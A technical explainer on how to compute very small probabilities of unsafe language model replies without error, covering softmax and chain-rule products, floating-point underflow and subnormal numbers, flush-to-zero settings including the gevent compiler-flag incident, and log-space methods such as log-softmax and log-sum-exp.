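# Computing very small probabilities of unsafe language model outputs: underflow, log space and rounding error

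## How a language model gives an output a probability, and how computers store small numbers

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. A chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its reply by drawing at random according to those probabilities. Nearly all of the probability usually goes to replies the developer would be content with. A little goes to replies nobody wants, such as working instructions for a poison, and safety evaluators try to measure how much. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies harmful outputs that occur between once in a hundred thousand and once in a billion times, which is too rare to find by running the model and counting. Calculating such a probability can involve far smaller numbers. Some are too small for a computer's usual number formats, and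 the software may then report zero, or some other wrong value, without a warning.

### From scores to probabilities

Language models read and write text as tokens, which include words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a special marker that ends the reply. A model's vocabulary, the full list of tokens available to it, often has a hundred thousand entries or more. At each step, the model takes the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The models that Parulekar and Liu study compute the logits by multiplying their last internal vector by a matrix. A logit can be any real number and means little until it is compared with the others.

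The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

p(token i) = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only four tokens have any real chance of coming first. "Canberra" has a logit of 5, "The" has 4, "It" has 3 and "Sydney", the start of a common wrong answer, has 1. The exponentials are 148.4, 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 225.8. "Canberra" therefore gets a probability of 0.657, and "Sydney" gets 2.7 / 225.8, or 0.012.

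Real distributions are often just as lopsided. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the five most likely tokens at one point in a model's answer: "know" at 49.75 percent, "have" at 43.91, "need" at 3.18, and two contractions at 2.47 and 0.49. The rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.2 percent. Spread over 100,000 tokens, that averages two in a hundred million each, so even a single token's probability can be very small.

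In exact arithmetic, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because an exponential is always greater than zero. Every possible reply therefore has a probability above zero, however absurd or dangerous it is. If software prints a zero, either the computer's arithmetic produced it or somebody chose a sampling setting that discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Another setting, the temperature, is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes rare tokens more likely, and one below 1 makes them less likely. At temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Because a reply's probability depends on these settings as well as the model, the examples here assume a temperature of 1 and no discarding.

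To get from one token to a whole reply, one multiplies. The chain rule of probability gives

p(x|c) = ∏ p(x_t | x_<t, c)

Here c is the prompt, x is the reply, x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is all the reply's tokens before position t. The sign ∏ means multiplying the factors for every position. The rule is exact and does not assume that the tokens are independent, because each factor takes the earlier tokens into account.

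The reply "Sydney." has three tokens: the word, the full stop and the end marker. The word has probability 0.012. If the full stop has probability 0.7 after "Sydney", and the end marker has probability 0.9 after the full stop, the whole reply has probability 0.012 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.0076. A real reply may have a thousand tokens, and because no factor can exceed 1, each additional token either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

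### Logarithms and nats

Very small probabilities are easier to handle as logarithms. The log probability of an outcome, ln p, is the power to which you raise e to get its probability p. It is zero for a certain outcome and becomes more negative as the outcome gets rarer. Its unit is the nat, and an outcome whose log probability is one nat lower is rarer by a factor of e. Powers of ten are easier to picture, and dividing ln p by about 2.303 gives log10 p, the logarithm to base 10.

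| p | ln p (nats) | log10 p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.301 |
| 0.0076 (the reply "Sydney.") | −4.88 | −2.12 |
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | −13.8 | −6 |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | −20.7 | −9 |
| 5.1 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | −1,000 | −434.3 |

The bottom row gives the probability of an ordinary thousand-token reply whose tokens have an average negative log probability of one nat, meaning that a typical token has a probability of about 0.37.

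It helps to check which base an author uses for logarithms. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the highest probability of a bad output among tens of thousands of queries. Their main method was off by an average of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 50. An error of 1.7 nats would be a factor of 5.5.

### Completion probability, event probability and deployment risk

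The figure of 0.0076 for "Sydney." is a completion probability, the probability that the model produces one exact sequence of tokens after a given prompt. The model could make the same mistake with other sequences, such as "Sydney" without the full stop, "It is Sydney." or "The capital of Australia is Sydney, of course!" The probability that the output has some property, such as naming Sydney as the capital, is called the event probability. It is the sum of the completion probabilities of all the replies that have the property. If that sum were 0.02 in this example, "Sydney." would account for 38% of it. A model could word a long harmful text in so many ways that one exact wording would account for almost none of the event probability.

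Deployment risk is the probability that the event happens at least once over a stated number of queries. If 100 people ask the model the Australian question, and each has a 2 percent chance of being told Sydney, the chance that at least one of them is told Sydney is about 87 percent. We now have three numbers for the same model and the same mistake, 0.0076, 0.02 and 0.87, and people could casually call any of them "the probability that the model says Sydney".

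Jones and colleagues call the event probability of one query its "elicitation probability" and call deployment risk "aggregate risk". They also measured completion probabilities, such as the probability of one fixed sentence on how to make chlorine gas. Measuring a completion probability takes only a single run of the model, but they acknowledge that the result may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. Drawing many replies and checking each for useful content measures that likelihood more closely but takes far more computation.

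In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call the event probability for a single prompt its "query-risk" and show that testing one reply per prompt can be badly misleading. They put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. Under greedy decoding, 1.6 percent of the questions got a harmful reply, but when they drew 10,000 replies to each question at temperature 1, 74 percent got at least one. For most of these questions, the event probability was small but not negligible, and a single greedy reply could not have revealed it.

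Parulekar and Liu estimate another kind of probability. Their models decode greedily, so a given prompt always leads to the same token. They estimate how often a prompt drawn at random from some distribution makes the model output a chosen token. This is still the probability of an event, but it is not directly comparable with a query-risk, where the prompt is fixed and the reply varies.

One-in-a-billion events matter because people use language models so much. In July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day. By July 2026 OpenAI's user base had grown to more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.6 billion messages a day, something with a one-in-a-billion chance on every message would happen two or three times a day on average. This crudely assumes that every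 message carries the same chance. A request for a pancake recipe is extremely unlikely to produce instructions for a nerve agent, and Jones and colleagues point out that much of the risk often sits in the few queries with the highest event probabilities. Even so, an evaluator cannot dismiss a probability for being tiny without knowing how many queries it applies to.

An average count is also different from a probability, though the two are easy to confuse. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and get 1. This is the average number of harmful outputs per day, while the probability of at least one is about 0.63.

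### Range and precision

Computers store most numbers that are not whole in floating point, which works like scientific notation but in base 2. In scientific notation, 0.0076 is 7.6 × 10⁻³. In floating point, it is +1.9456 × 2⁻⁸. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent, which is the power of two, and a significand, which holds the digits and normally lies between 1 and 2. Each format has a fixed number of bits (binary digits), and the formats used for language models divide them differently between the exponent and the significand.

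| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Decimal digits, roughly | Machine epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 64 | 11 | 52 | 16 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Single precision | 32 | 8 | 23 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Half precision | 16 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ |

The exponent bits determine a format's range, meaning how large and how close to zero a number can get. The significand bits determine its precision, meaning how many digits it keeps. Machine epsilon, the usual measure of precision, is the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can hold. (Some textbooks use the name for half that gap.) Rounding replaces a number with the nearest one the format can hold, so within the normal range a single rounding changes a number by at most half of machine epsilon, relative to its size. Yuan and colleagues give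 the example of 1.00012. Single precision stores it with an error of about 4 in a hundred million. Half precision and bfloat16 both store it as exactly 1, because the next larger numbers they can hold are about 1.001 and 1.008, respectively.

Half precision and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 covers a wider range of magnitudes with less precision. Bfloat16 can store 10⁻³⁰ to within about 0.4 percent, while half precision rounds it to zero because it has too few exponent bits. Half precision stores 1.001 as 1.00098, while bfloat16 rounds it to 1.

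Underflow occurs when the true result is closer to zero than the format's exponents can represent, so the computer stores it inexactly or as zero. Rounding error occurs when the result is well within range but has more digits than the significand can hold. One rounding in double precision changes the result by about one part in 10¹⁶, whereas an underflow to zero loses the number entirely, and the program can't recover it from the stored zero.

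Machine epsilon describes the spacing between numbers near 1, though people sometimes take it for the smallest number a format can hold. Double precision can store 10⁻³⁰⁰ to its full sixteen digits, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1 because 1 is the nearest double. A program that computes the chance of a safe reply as 1 − 10⁻¹⁷, then subtracts this from 1 to recover the chance of an unsafe one, therefore gets zero, even though every number involved was in range. In *orderStatMoments*, which describes a statistics package, Wu and Tong (2026) warn of this loss for probabilities very close to 1.

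They also warn that a product of many factors can go out of range partway through the calculation even when the final answer is within range. One coefficient in their formulas is a ratio of factorials, and computing it from those factorials fails for sample sizes of 171 or more, because 171 factorial exceeds the largest double, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Language model probabilities can instead be too small. For one harmful question to Microsoft's Phi-4, Angell and colleagues estimated an event probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which both single and double precision can represent. The completion probabilities used in such an estimate can be hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller, and those are the numbers that underflow. Working with their logarithms avoids this, since all four formats can represent a number like −1,000, but it doesn't recover the precision lost when the model computed its logits in bfloat16.

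## When multiplying token probabilities gives zero

The most direct way to compute a completion's probability is to apply the chain rule as written, starting with 1 and multiplying by each token's probability in turn. Suppose every token in a reply has a probability of 0.5. The running product is 0.00098 after 10 tokens, 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ after 100, and 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰² after 1,000. In double precision all of these products are exact, because halving a binary number lowers its exponent by one and leaves its digits unchanged. At token 1,075, however, the product becomes zero, and it stays zero for the rest of the reply.

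How small a product can get before it becomes zero depends on the number format. The powers of two in the table below come from *Floating-Point Computation*, part of NVIDIA's GPU programming guide. Normal numbers have all the digits their format allows, while subnormal numbers, which lie in the narrow band between zero and the smallest normal number, have fewer.

| Format | Smallest normal number | Its natural logarithm | Smallest subnormal number | Its natural logarithm |
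|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 2⁻¹⁰²² (2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸) | −708.4 | 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ (4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴) | −744.4 |
| Single precision | 2⁻¹²⁶ (1.2 × 10⁻³⁸) | −87.3 | 2⁻¹⁴⁹ (1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵) | −103.3 |
| Half precision | 2⁻¹⁴ (6.1 × 10⁻⁵) | −9.7 | 2⁻²⁴ (6.0 × 10⁻⁸) | −16.6 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻¹²⁶ (1.2 × 10⁻³⁸) | −87.3 | 2⁻¹³³ (9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹) | −92.2 |

After n tokens of probability 0.5, the product is 2⁻ⁿ. In double precision, it reaches the smallest subnormal number, 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, at token 1,074. The exact product after one more token, 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵, is halfway between that number and zero. The usual rounding rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, so the result is zero. Some programs turn on flush to zero, a setting that replaces every subnormal result with zero, and the product then becomes zero sooner.

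| Format | Product becomes zero at token | With flush to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1,075 | 1,023 |
| Single precision | 150 | 127 |
| Half precision | 25 | 15 |
| bfloat16 | 134 | 127 |

In half precision, the product of token probabilities rounds to zero before the end of a long sentence. Even a single token's probability can round to zero, because half precision does this to anything at or below 3 × 10⁻⁸, and many of the unlikely tokens in a large vocabulary have smaller probabilities.

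Real tokens have unequal probabilities, so the relevant quantity is their geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n probabilities. The true product falls below double precision's range when the geometric mean is at or below 2^(−1075/n). For single precision, the threshold is 2^(−150/n). Short texts are therefore fairly unlikely to give zero. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) gives the example of a 50-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9. Its completion probability is 0.0052, which all four formats can hold. A 50-token passage falls below single precision's range only if the geometric mean is 0.125 or lower. For a reply of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.90 in single precision and 0.47 in double.

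### Ordinary answers underflow too

Whether the product reaches zero depends on the length of the reply and how predictable its tokens are. Harmfulness has no direct effect, so the probability of a long answer about growing tomatoes underflows just as that of a long harmful answer does.

Measurements of ordinary output show how soon this can happen. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured a model's "branching factor", roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's real distribution. It equals e raised to the average entropy per token, where entropy is the expected negative log probability of the next token. They sampled from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on exam questions, news writing, stories and other tasks, and compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which have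 been trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Over whole replies, alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5. At the beginning of a reply, the difference could be as large as 12 for a base model against 1.2 for an aligned one.

For long outputs, the negative log probability per token comes close to this entropy, so the log probability of a typical reply falls steadily as the reply gets longer. It falls by ln 12, or about 2.5 nats, per token when the branching factor is 12, and by 0.18 nats when it is 1.2. If the factor stayed at 12, the completion probability would fall below single precision's range after 42 tokens and double precision's after 300. At a constant 1.2, this would take about 570 and 4,100 tokens. These figures are rough. The branching factor usually falls as a reply goes on, so the probability of a base model's reply would probably stay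 within double precision's range for more than 300 tokens. However, Yang and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens before sampling, which tends to make the measured factor smaller than that of the full distribution.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a paper on training models to favour replies they already consider probable, puts underflow at "a few hundred tokens". This seems about right for single precision, where token probabilities with a geometric mean of 0.7 would multiply to zero after just over 290 tokens. Double precision would underflow that early only on much less predictable text, with a mean near 0.1. Methods of this kind also raise a reply's probability to a power greater than 1, so underflow happens after fewer tokens. Squaring a probability doubles its logarithm, so a reply at −400 nats, which is within double precision's range, moves to −800 nats and underflows.

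A computed zero is no evidence of safety. In double precision, a harmless thousand-token reply at one nat per token comes out as zero, while a blunt harmful reply of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, comes out as 10⁻¹⁰. Anyone who took the zero at face value would conclude that the model can give only the harmful reply. The long harmless replies to a question might have a combined probability of 0.999 even though each one, computed separately, comes out as zero.

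Base models have more varied output than models with safety training, so at a given length, the probabilities of their sampled replies underflow to zero more often. An evaluator who treated zeros as a sign of safety would wrongly rate the base model as safer.

### Ties, infinities and passed tests

A zero can also spoil later steps that use the completion probability, which is commonly used to rank replies. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N replies to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest completion probability. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, ran it with 8, 16 and 32 replies of up to 3,072 tokens each, and avoided underflow by using log probabilities. A program that multiplied probabilities in double precision would get zero for a 3,072-token reply if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was about 0.78 or lower. If all 32 products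 were zero, Python's `max` function would return the first reply, because it resolves ties that way, and generating the other 31 would have been wasted work.

Benchmark scores might not expose the fault. Zenn and Geiping found that, among replies to the same prompt, completion probability is not a good indicator of correctness. An arbitrary choice could therefore score about as well as the intended one, and the programmer would have no reason to look for a bug.

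*HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare questions, ranks the possible answers to a question by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. If a program computes this mean by multiplying 200 probabilities of 0.5 in 32-bit precision and then taking the 200th root, it gets zero instead of 0.5, because the product is rounded to zero before the root is taken. *HEAD-QA v2* avoids this by averaging logarithms. It also does all its calculations in 32-bit precision for stability, but that alone would not have prevented underflow for long answers.

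Taking the logarithm after the product has underflowed doesn't help either, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Python's `math.log` raises an error when given zero, NumPy returns minus infinity with a warning, and PyTorch, which many language models run on, returns minus infinity without one. A single minus infinity among a thousand log probabilities makes their average minus infinity. Subtracting one minus infinity from another gives NaN ("not a number").

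Suppose a safety test flags a reply if its probability is greater than one in a billion. A reply whose computed probability is zero passes. If the test uses natural logarithms, the threshold is −20.7, and a reply with a value of minus infinity passes too. NaN also passes, because the floating-point standard makes every ordering comparison with NaN false. Rewriting the test so that a reply passes only when its value is below the threshold would catch NaN, but zero and minus infinity would still pass.

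This test would be flawed even with exact arithmetic, because it compares the probability of one exact wording with a threshold of one in a billion. Thirty tokens of probability 0.5 each are enough to bring a completion below that threshold, so almost any paragraph passes, whether harmful or not. But a log probability of −693 for a thousand-token reply might make the evaluator suspicious, whereas a zero looks like the best possible result.

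Zeros also cause problems when researchers score their estimates of rare events. Parulekar and Liu point out that two scores from earlier work fail when the estimate is exactly zero: the squared error between logarithms, and the Itakura–Saito loss, which involves the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. Earlier researchers avoided this with a calibration step, but it requires knowing the true probabilities of some events. An estimate of zero can result from underflow or from drawing samples that don't include the event. The scores fail in both cases, and researchers can't tell from the zero alone which one occurred.

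Programmers cannot count on a warning when underflow occurs. NumPy ignores underflow by default, and programs running on NVIDIA GPUs have no mechanism for detecting floating-point exceptions such as underflow.

### Subnormal numbers and the product that stops falling

Subnormal numbers fill the gap between zero and the smallest normal floating-point number, so a shrinking product loses precision gradually before it becomes zero. A normal number has a significand that begins with 1. Once the exponent has reached its lowest value, the format can represent smaller numbers only by letting the significand begin with 0, and each leading zero removes one bit of precision. In double precision, the subnormal numbers are the integer multiples of 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ from 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ itself up to (2⁵² − 1) × 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴. Without them, the gap between zero and the smallest normal number would be 2⁵² times as wide as the gap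 between that number and the next one up.

Numbers lose digits slowly at first. The number 10⁻³²⁰ is about 2,024 units, so rounding to the nearest unit changes it by at most 0.025 percent. The computer stores 10⁻³²³, which is about two units, as 9.88 × 10⁻³²⁴, which is 1.2 percent too low. It rounds 1.5 units to either one or two, an error of a third.

Rounding to whole units can stop a running product from shrinking before it reaches zero. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9 and the product has fallen to 10 units. The next token brings it to 9. The one after that gives 8.1, which rounds to 8, and the next three bring it to 7, 6 and 5. Multiplying 5 by 0.9 should give 4.5, but double precision stores 0.9 as a very slightly larger number, so the result is slightly more than 4.5 and rounds back up to 5. The product therefore stays at 5 units, or about 2.5 × 10⁻³²³, from a little after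 token 7,000. By token 10,000 the true value is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁸, and the computed one is too large by a factor of about 10¹³⁵.

In single precision, the stored value of 0.9 is slightly too small instead of slightly too large. Multiplying 5 units by it therefore rounds to 4, and the product stays at 4 units, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁴⁵, with each further multiplication.

Repeatedly multiplying by any constant probability above 0.5 stalls before reaching zero, because even a product of one unit becomes more than half a unit, which rounds back up to one. With 0.99 in double precision, the product sticks at about 2.4 × 10⁻³²². Most real replies also contain some less predictable tokens, which can make the product shrink again. If the product is stuck at 5 units, three tokens of probability 0.5 take it to 2, then 1, then zero. Stalling is mainly a risk with very long and very predictable text, such as standard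 computer code or a passage the model has memorised.

A stalled product is arguably worse than a zero because it looks like a real measurement. It can also reverse a ranking. A reply of 10,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, gets 2.5 × 10⁻³²³, and a reply of 1,075 tokens, each with probability 0.5, gets zero. The program ranks the long reply first, although the short one is about 10¹³⁴ times more probable.

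Subnormal numbers extend double precision by only about 36 nats, lowering the natural log of its smallest positive number from −708.4 to −744.4. At one nat per token, that covers one or two more sentences of a reply that is already about 700 tokens long. Subnormals add 16 nats to single precision and 5 to bfloat16. Half precision gains only 7, but that is a large share of its total of less than 17.

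When a program multiplies the token probabilities of a long reply, the product passes through the subnormal range of double precision before it reaches zero. In a discussion on the Python forum, *Gevent breaks floating point subnormals*, one contributor expected that well-tested programs would almost never get near this range, which is probably true of most other software.

A wider number format only delays underflow. NVIDIA lists a 128-bit format, quad precision, which its newer GPUs support. The smallest subnormal number in this format is 2⁻¹⁶⁴⁹⁴, so if every token has probability 0.5, the product becomes zero at token 16,495. Some models generate more tokens than that for a single hard problem. Adding log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities avoids underflow at any practical length and works in ordinary double precision.

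### Who sets flush to zero

Flush to zero speeds up programs that don't need subnormal numbers. Some processors handle these numbers slowly, sometimes a hundred times more slowly than normal ones according to trofi (2023), in *-Ofast and -ffast-math non-local effects*. The processors in most PCs and servers have two separate switches. One, usually called FTZ, replaces a subnormal result with zero. The other, DAZ (for "denormals are zero", denormal being another word for subnormal), treats a subnormal input as zero. Neither changes a subnormal number that is already in memory. In a program trofi shows, the same stored value prints as 8.5 × 10⁻³¹⁴ while a standard test classifies it as zero.

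Flush to zero makes a running product reach zero sooner and prevents it from getting stuck just above zero. If every token has probability 0.9, the double-precision product becomes zero at token 6,724 with flush to zero, but never reaches zero without it.

A programmer can choose to have subnormal numbers replaced with zero. In PyTorch, the function *torch.set_flush_denormal* does this, and its documentation shows a stored 10⁻³²³ becoming 0. The function affects only the CPU, the computer's main processor. On GPUs, the programmer makes the choice when compiling the code, which means translating it into instructions for the chip. NVIDIA's compiler keeps subnormal numbers by default, but the option `-ftz=true` replaces them with zero, as does `--use_fast_math`, which includes it. NVIDIA explains that the option adds a modifier to individual add, multiply and multiply-add instructions, so it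 affects only code compiled that way.

Some hardware flushes subnormal numbers to zero even when the user has not enabled this. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* reports that the matrix instructions of AMD's MI200 GPUs flush subnormal inputs and outputs in half precision and bfloat16, but not in single or double precision. The other AMD GPUs that PyTorch supports do not have this problem. The flushing matters little for a running product, because PyTorch uses the affected instructions only for matrix multiplications and convolutions. Since neural networks rely on these operations, it could slightly change the logits, and so the probabilities that go into the product.

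### A compiler flag that changed other people's arithmetic

Software can also turn on flush to zero by accident. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University described one case in his September 2022 blog post *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!* While he was loading a language model with Hugging Face software, NumPy warned that the smallest subnormal number was zero. The cause was gevent, a networking library with no obvious need for floating-point arithmetic.

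Gevent's developers had compiled it with `-Ofast`, an option for producing the fastest possible code. This option turns on `-ffast-math`, which at that time made the compiler GCC add a small piece of startup code to the library. When a Python program loaded the library, the startup code set both FTZ and DAZ for all the arithmetic that followed, including arithmetic in other people's code. Dolan-Gavitt found that even loading a library compiled from an empty file with `-Ofast` disabled subnormal numbers.

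He then downloaded about 270,000 compiled package files from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and searched some 2.4 million libraries inside them for the startup code. He found it in 5,830 libraries from 49 packages. More than 2,500 other packages depended on one of the 49, and the affected packages had at least 9.7 million downloads in a month. People use two of the 49, ctranslate2 and Intel's neural-compressor, to run or compress neural networks. His scan covered every published version, so some of the 49 may already have stopped using the option.

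It is hard to know how much harm this did. Andrew Haley, who works on the Java language, found that the same startup code could affect Java programs. In *DSO created with -ffast-math breaks Java floating-point arithmetic* (2022), he wrote that "people get slightly inaccurate results, which they don't notice."

These findings no longer apply to up-to-date software. According to gevent's *Changelog*, the developers first tried to remove the option in December 2021, but asking for ordinary arithmetic had no effect while `-Ofast` was still on. The changelog lists the option as "truly" disabled in version 22.08.0, released on 8 October 2022.

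The compilers took longer to fix: Andy Lutomirski reported the problem to GCC's developers in November 2012, and they changed GCC in December 2022. In the discussion of his report, Lutomirski (2012), *-funsafe-math-optimizations is unexpectedly harmful, especially w/ -shared*, one developer suggested in 2022 that people harmed by the option should stop using it. Lutomirski replied that he was harmed when other people used it. Since version 13, GCC no longer adds the startup code to shared libraries, which are files that other programs load. Clang, the other widely used compiler for such code, made a similar change in LLVM's *Disable FTZ/DAZ when compiling shared libraries by default* (2024). Clang's developers have also deprecated `-Ofast`, which they call "somewhat misleading" as an optimization level in a release note quoted by Ballman (2024), *Ofast deprecation clarifications*.

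The problem can still occur. GCC still adds the startup code when it compiles a complete program with one of these options, and the setting then applies to every library the program uses. Libraries compiled with older versions of GCC also contain the code, and an evaluator who pins old package versions to keep results reproducible may well have one installed.

Checking takes one line of Python, after `import sys`:

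`sys.float_info.min / 2 != 0.0`

This halves the smallest normal double. `True` means that subnormal numbers work, and `False` means that the processor is flushing them to zero. A quicker check is to type `5e-324` at the Python prompt and see whether it prints back as 0.0. Either check should run after the program has loaded all its packages, since loading one of them may change the setting, and in the same thread as the calculation. A thread is one of several streams of instructions that a program runs side by side, and each has its own copy of the setting. When Dolan-Gavitt loaded an affected library in one of four threads, only that thread began flushing to zero. Two threads of the same program could therefore multiply the same 1,050 token probabilities of 0.5 and get different results, 8.3 × 10⁻³¹⁷ in one and zero in the other. These checks cover only the CPU. A GPU needs its own, such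 as halving 2⁻¹²⁶ in single precision on the GPU.

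## Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities

The logarithm of a product equals the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a program can score a reply without ever forming the product that underflows:

ln p(x|c) = Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_<t, c)

At one nat per token, even a million-token reply would have a log probability of only −1,000,000, which double precision can easily represent. Statisticians have long worked with log probabilities. For example, the statistical programming language Stan does all its probability calculations on logarithms (Xu, Cox and Rixner, 2025, *Design and accuracy trade-offs in Computational Statistics*).

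### From logits to a log probability

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives z_a − ln Σ_j e^(z_j) for token a. Computing the sum directly is unsafe because an exponential can overflow, or exceed the largest number the format can hold. This happens when a logit is above 88.7 in single precision or above 11 in half precision. Some models have much larger logits. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a median of 1,061 for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and e^1,061 is too large even for double precision.

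Only the differences between logits affect the softmax, so the program can first subtract the largest logit, m, from all of them. The resulting formula is called log-softmax:

ln p(a) = z_a − m − ln Σ_j e^(z_j − m)

The whole calculation for a reply goes like this:

1. Run the model once on the prompt followed by the reply, and keep its logits. The logits for the reply's first token are the ones the model outputs after reading the last token of the prompt.
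2. At each position, find the largest logit and subtract it from all the others and from itself.
3. Exponentiate the shifted logits, add them up, and take the logarithm of the sum.
4. Take the shifted logit of the token that the reply actually has at that position, and subtract the logarithm from step 3.
5. Add the results for all the reply's tokens, including the end marker.

In the Australian example, the logits were 5 for "Canberra", 4 for "The", 3 for "It" and 1 for "Sydney". Subtracting 5 from each gives 0, −1, −2 and −4. The exponentials of these are 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to 1.522, whose logarithm is 0.420. "Sydney" therefore has a log probability of −4 − 0.420, or −4.42. The full stop, with probability 0.7, contributes −0.357, and the end marker, with probability 0.9, contributes −0.105. The total is −4.88, the same as the logarithm of 0.0076.

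After the shift, the largest exponential is exactly 1. The sum therefore lies between 1 and the size of the vocabulary, and its logarithm lies between 0 and about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000. Nothing can overflow, and the program never takes the logarithm of zero. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026), all the major machine-learning frameworks, including PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow, subtract the maximum this way.

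The order of the subtractions slightly affects the rounding error. If the largest logit, m, is 1,061, a program could add 0.420 to m and then subtract the total from z_a. Single precision stores numbers of that size in steps of 0.00012, so rounding the total can introduce an error of up to 0.00006 nats per token. Subtracting m from z_a first leaves smaller numbers, which single precision stores in finer steps.

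### Why softmax followed by a logarithm fails

Small exponentials can underflow when a program computes the softmax first and then takes the logarithm of its output, even though this is mathematically equivalent to computing the log probability directly. Subtracting the largest logit prevents overflow but not underflow. In single precision, the exponential of anything below about −104 rounds to zero.

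If a token's logit is more than about 104 below the largest, its computed probability is exactly zero. Suppose the top logit is 60 and the reply contains a token whose logit is −50. Log-softmax gives that token a log probability of about −110. Softmax followed by a logarithm gives minus infinity, which makes the reply's total log probability minus infinity too, regardless of its other tokens.

Gaps of 104 nats are probably uncommon in practice, but the limit falls to 87 nats with flush to zero and to 17 nats in half precision.

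Underflow inside a softmax is often harmless. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose attention mechanism, the part that decides how much each earlier token counts, gives distant tokens weights so small that they underflow to zero. Training models with a limit that prevented this did not change their performance on standard benchmarks. The weights are used in a weighted average, where a weight of 10⁻⁴⁵ makes almost no difference. Underflow does matter to an evaluator who wants the log probability of one unlikely token, because that small number is the result they need, with no larger terms to outweigh the error.

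### Adding a small constant before the logarithm

A common way to avoid minus infinity is to compute ln(p + 10⁻¹⁰) instead of ln p. This stops the error messages, but it also prevents any token's recorded log probability from falling below ln(10⁻¹⁰), which is about −23.03. If a token's true log probability is −50, the program records −23.03 and overstates the token's probability by a factor of about 5 × 10¹¹. Three such tokens should add −150 to a reply's log probability, but the program adds only about −69.

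This error makes a harmful reply look more likely than it is. It can also hide a change, even though overestimating the risk may seem safe. Suppose safety training lowers the log probability of a dangerous token from −25 to −60. With the added constant, the recorded value only falls from −22.90 to −23.03, and the evaluator concludes that the training did almost nothing. Similarly, two replies that each contain one very rare token may look equally likely when one is trillions of times less likely than the other.

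A smaller constant lowers the floor but doesn't remove it. In half precision, 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to zero, so adding it to a zero has no effect and the logarithm is again minus infinity. Replacing every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰ has much the same drawbacks as adding the constant.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a similar habit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it can't be negative. PyTorch users have been reporting negative values since 2019, and the usual advice is to replace them with zero. The paper points out that this removes the negative values without fixing the error, since many of the inaccurate values are positive and look normal. Working with log probabilities makes this kind of patch unnecessary, because log-softmax never turns a small probability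 into zero.

### Log-sum-exp

Sometimes a program has to add probabilities that it holds only as logarithms, for example those of two wordings of the same harmful answer. Log-sum-exp does this. To derive it, take any number a and factor e^a out of the sum:

ln Σ_i e^(x_i) = ln(e^a Σ_i e^(x_i − a)) = a + ln Σ_i e^(x_i − a)

Setting a to the largest x_i makes the largest exponential equal to 1, as in log-softmax, which is a logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits.

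Xu and colleagues give the example of −1,000 and −999. In double precision, both exponentials underflow to zero, so a program that adds them ends up taking the logarithm of zero. With the shift, the answer is −999 + ln(e⁻¹ + 1), or about −998.687.

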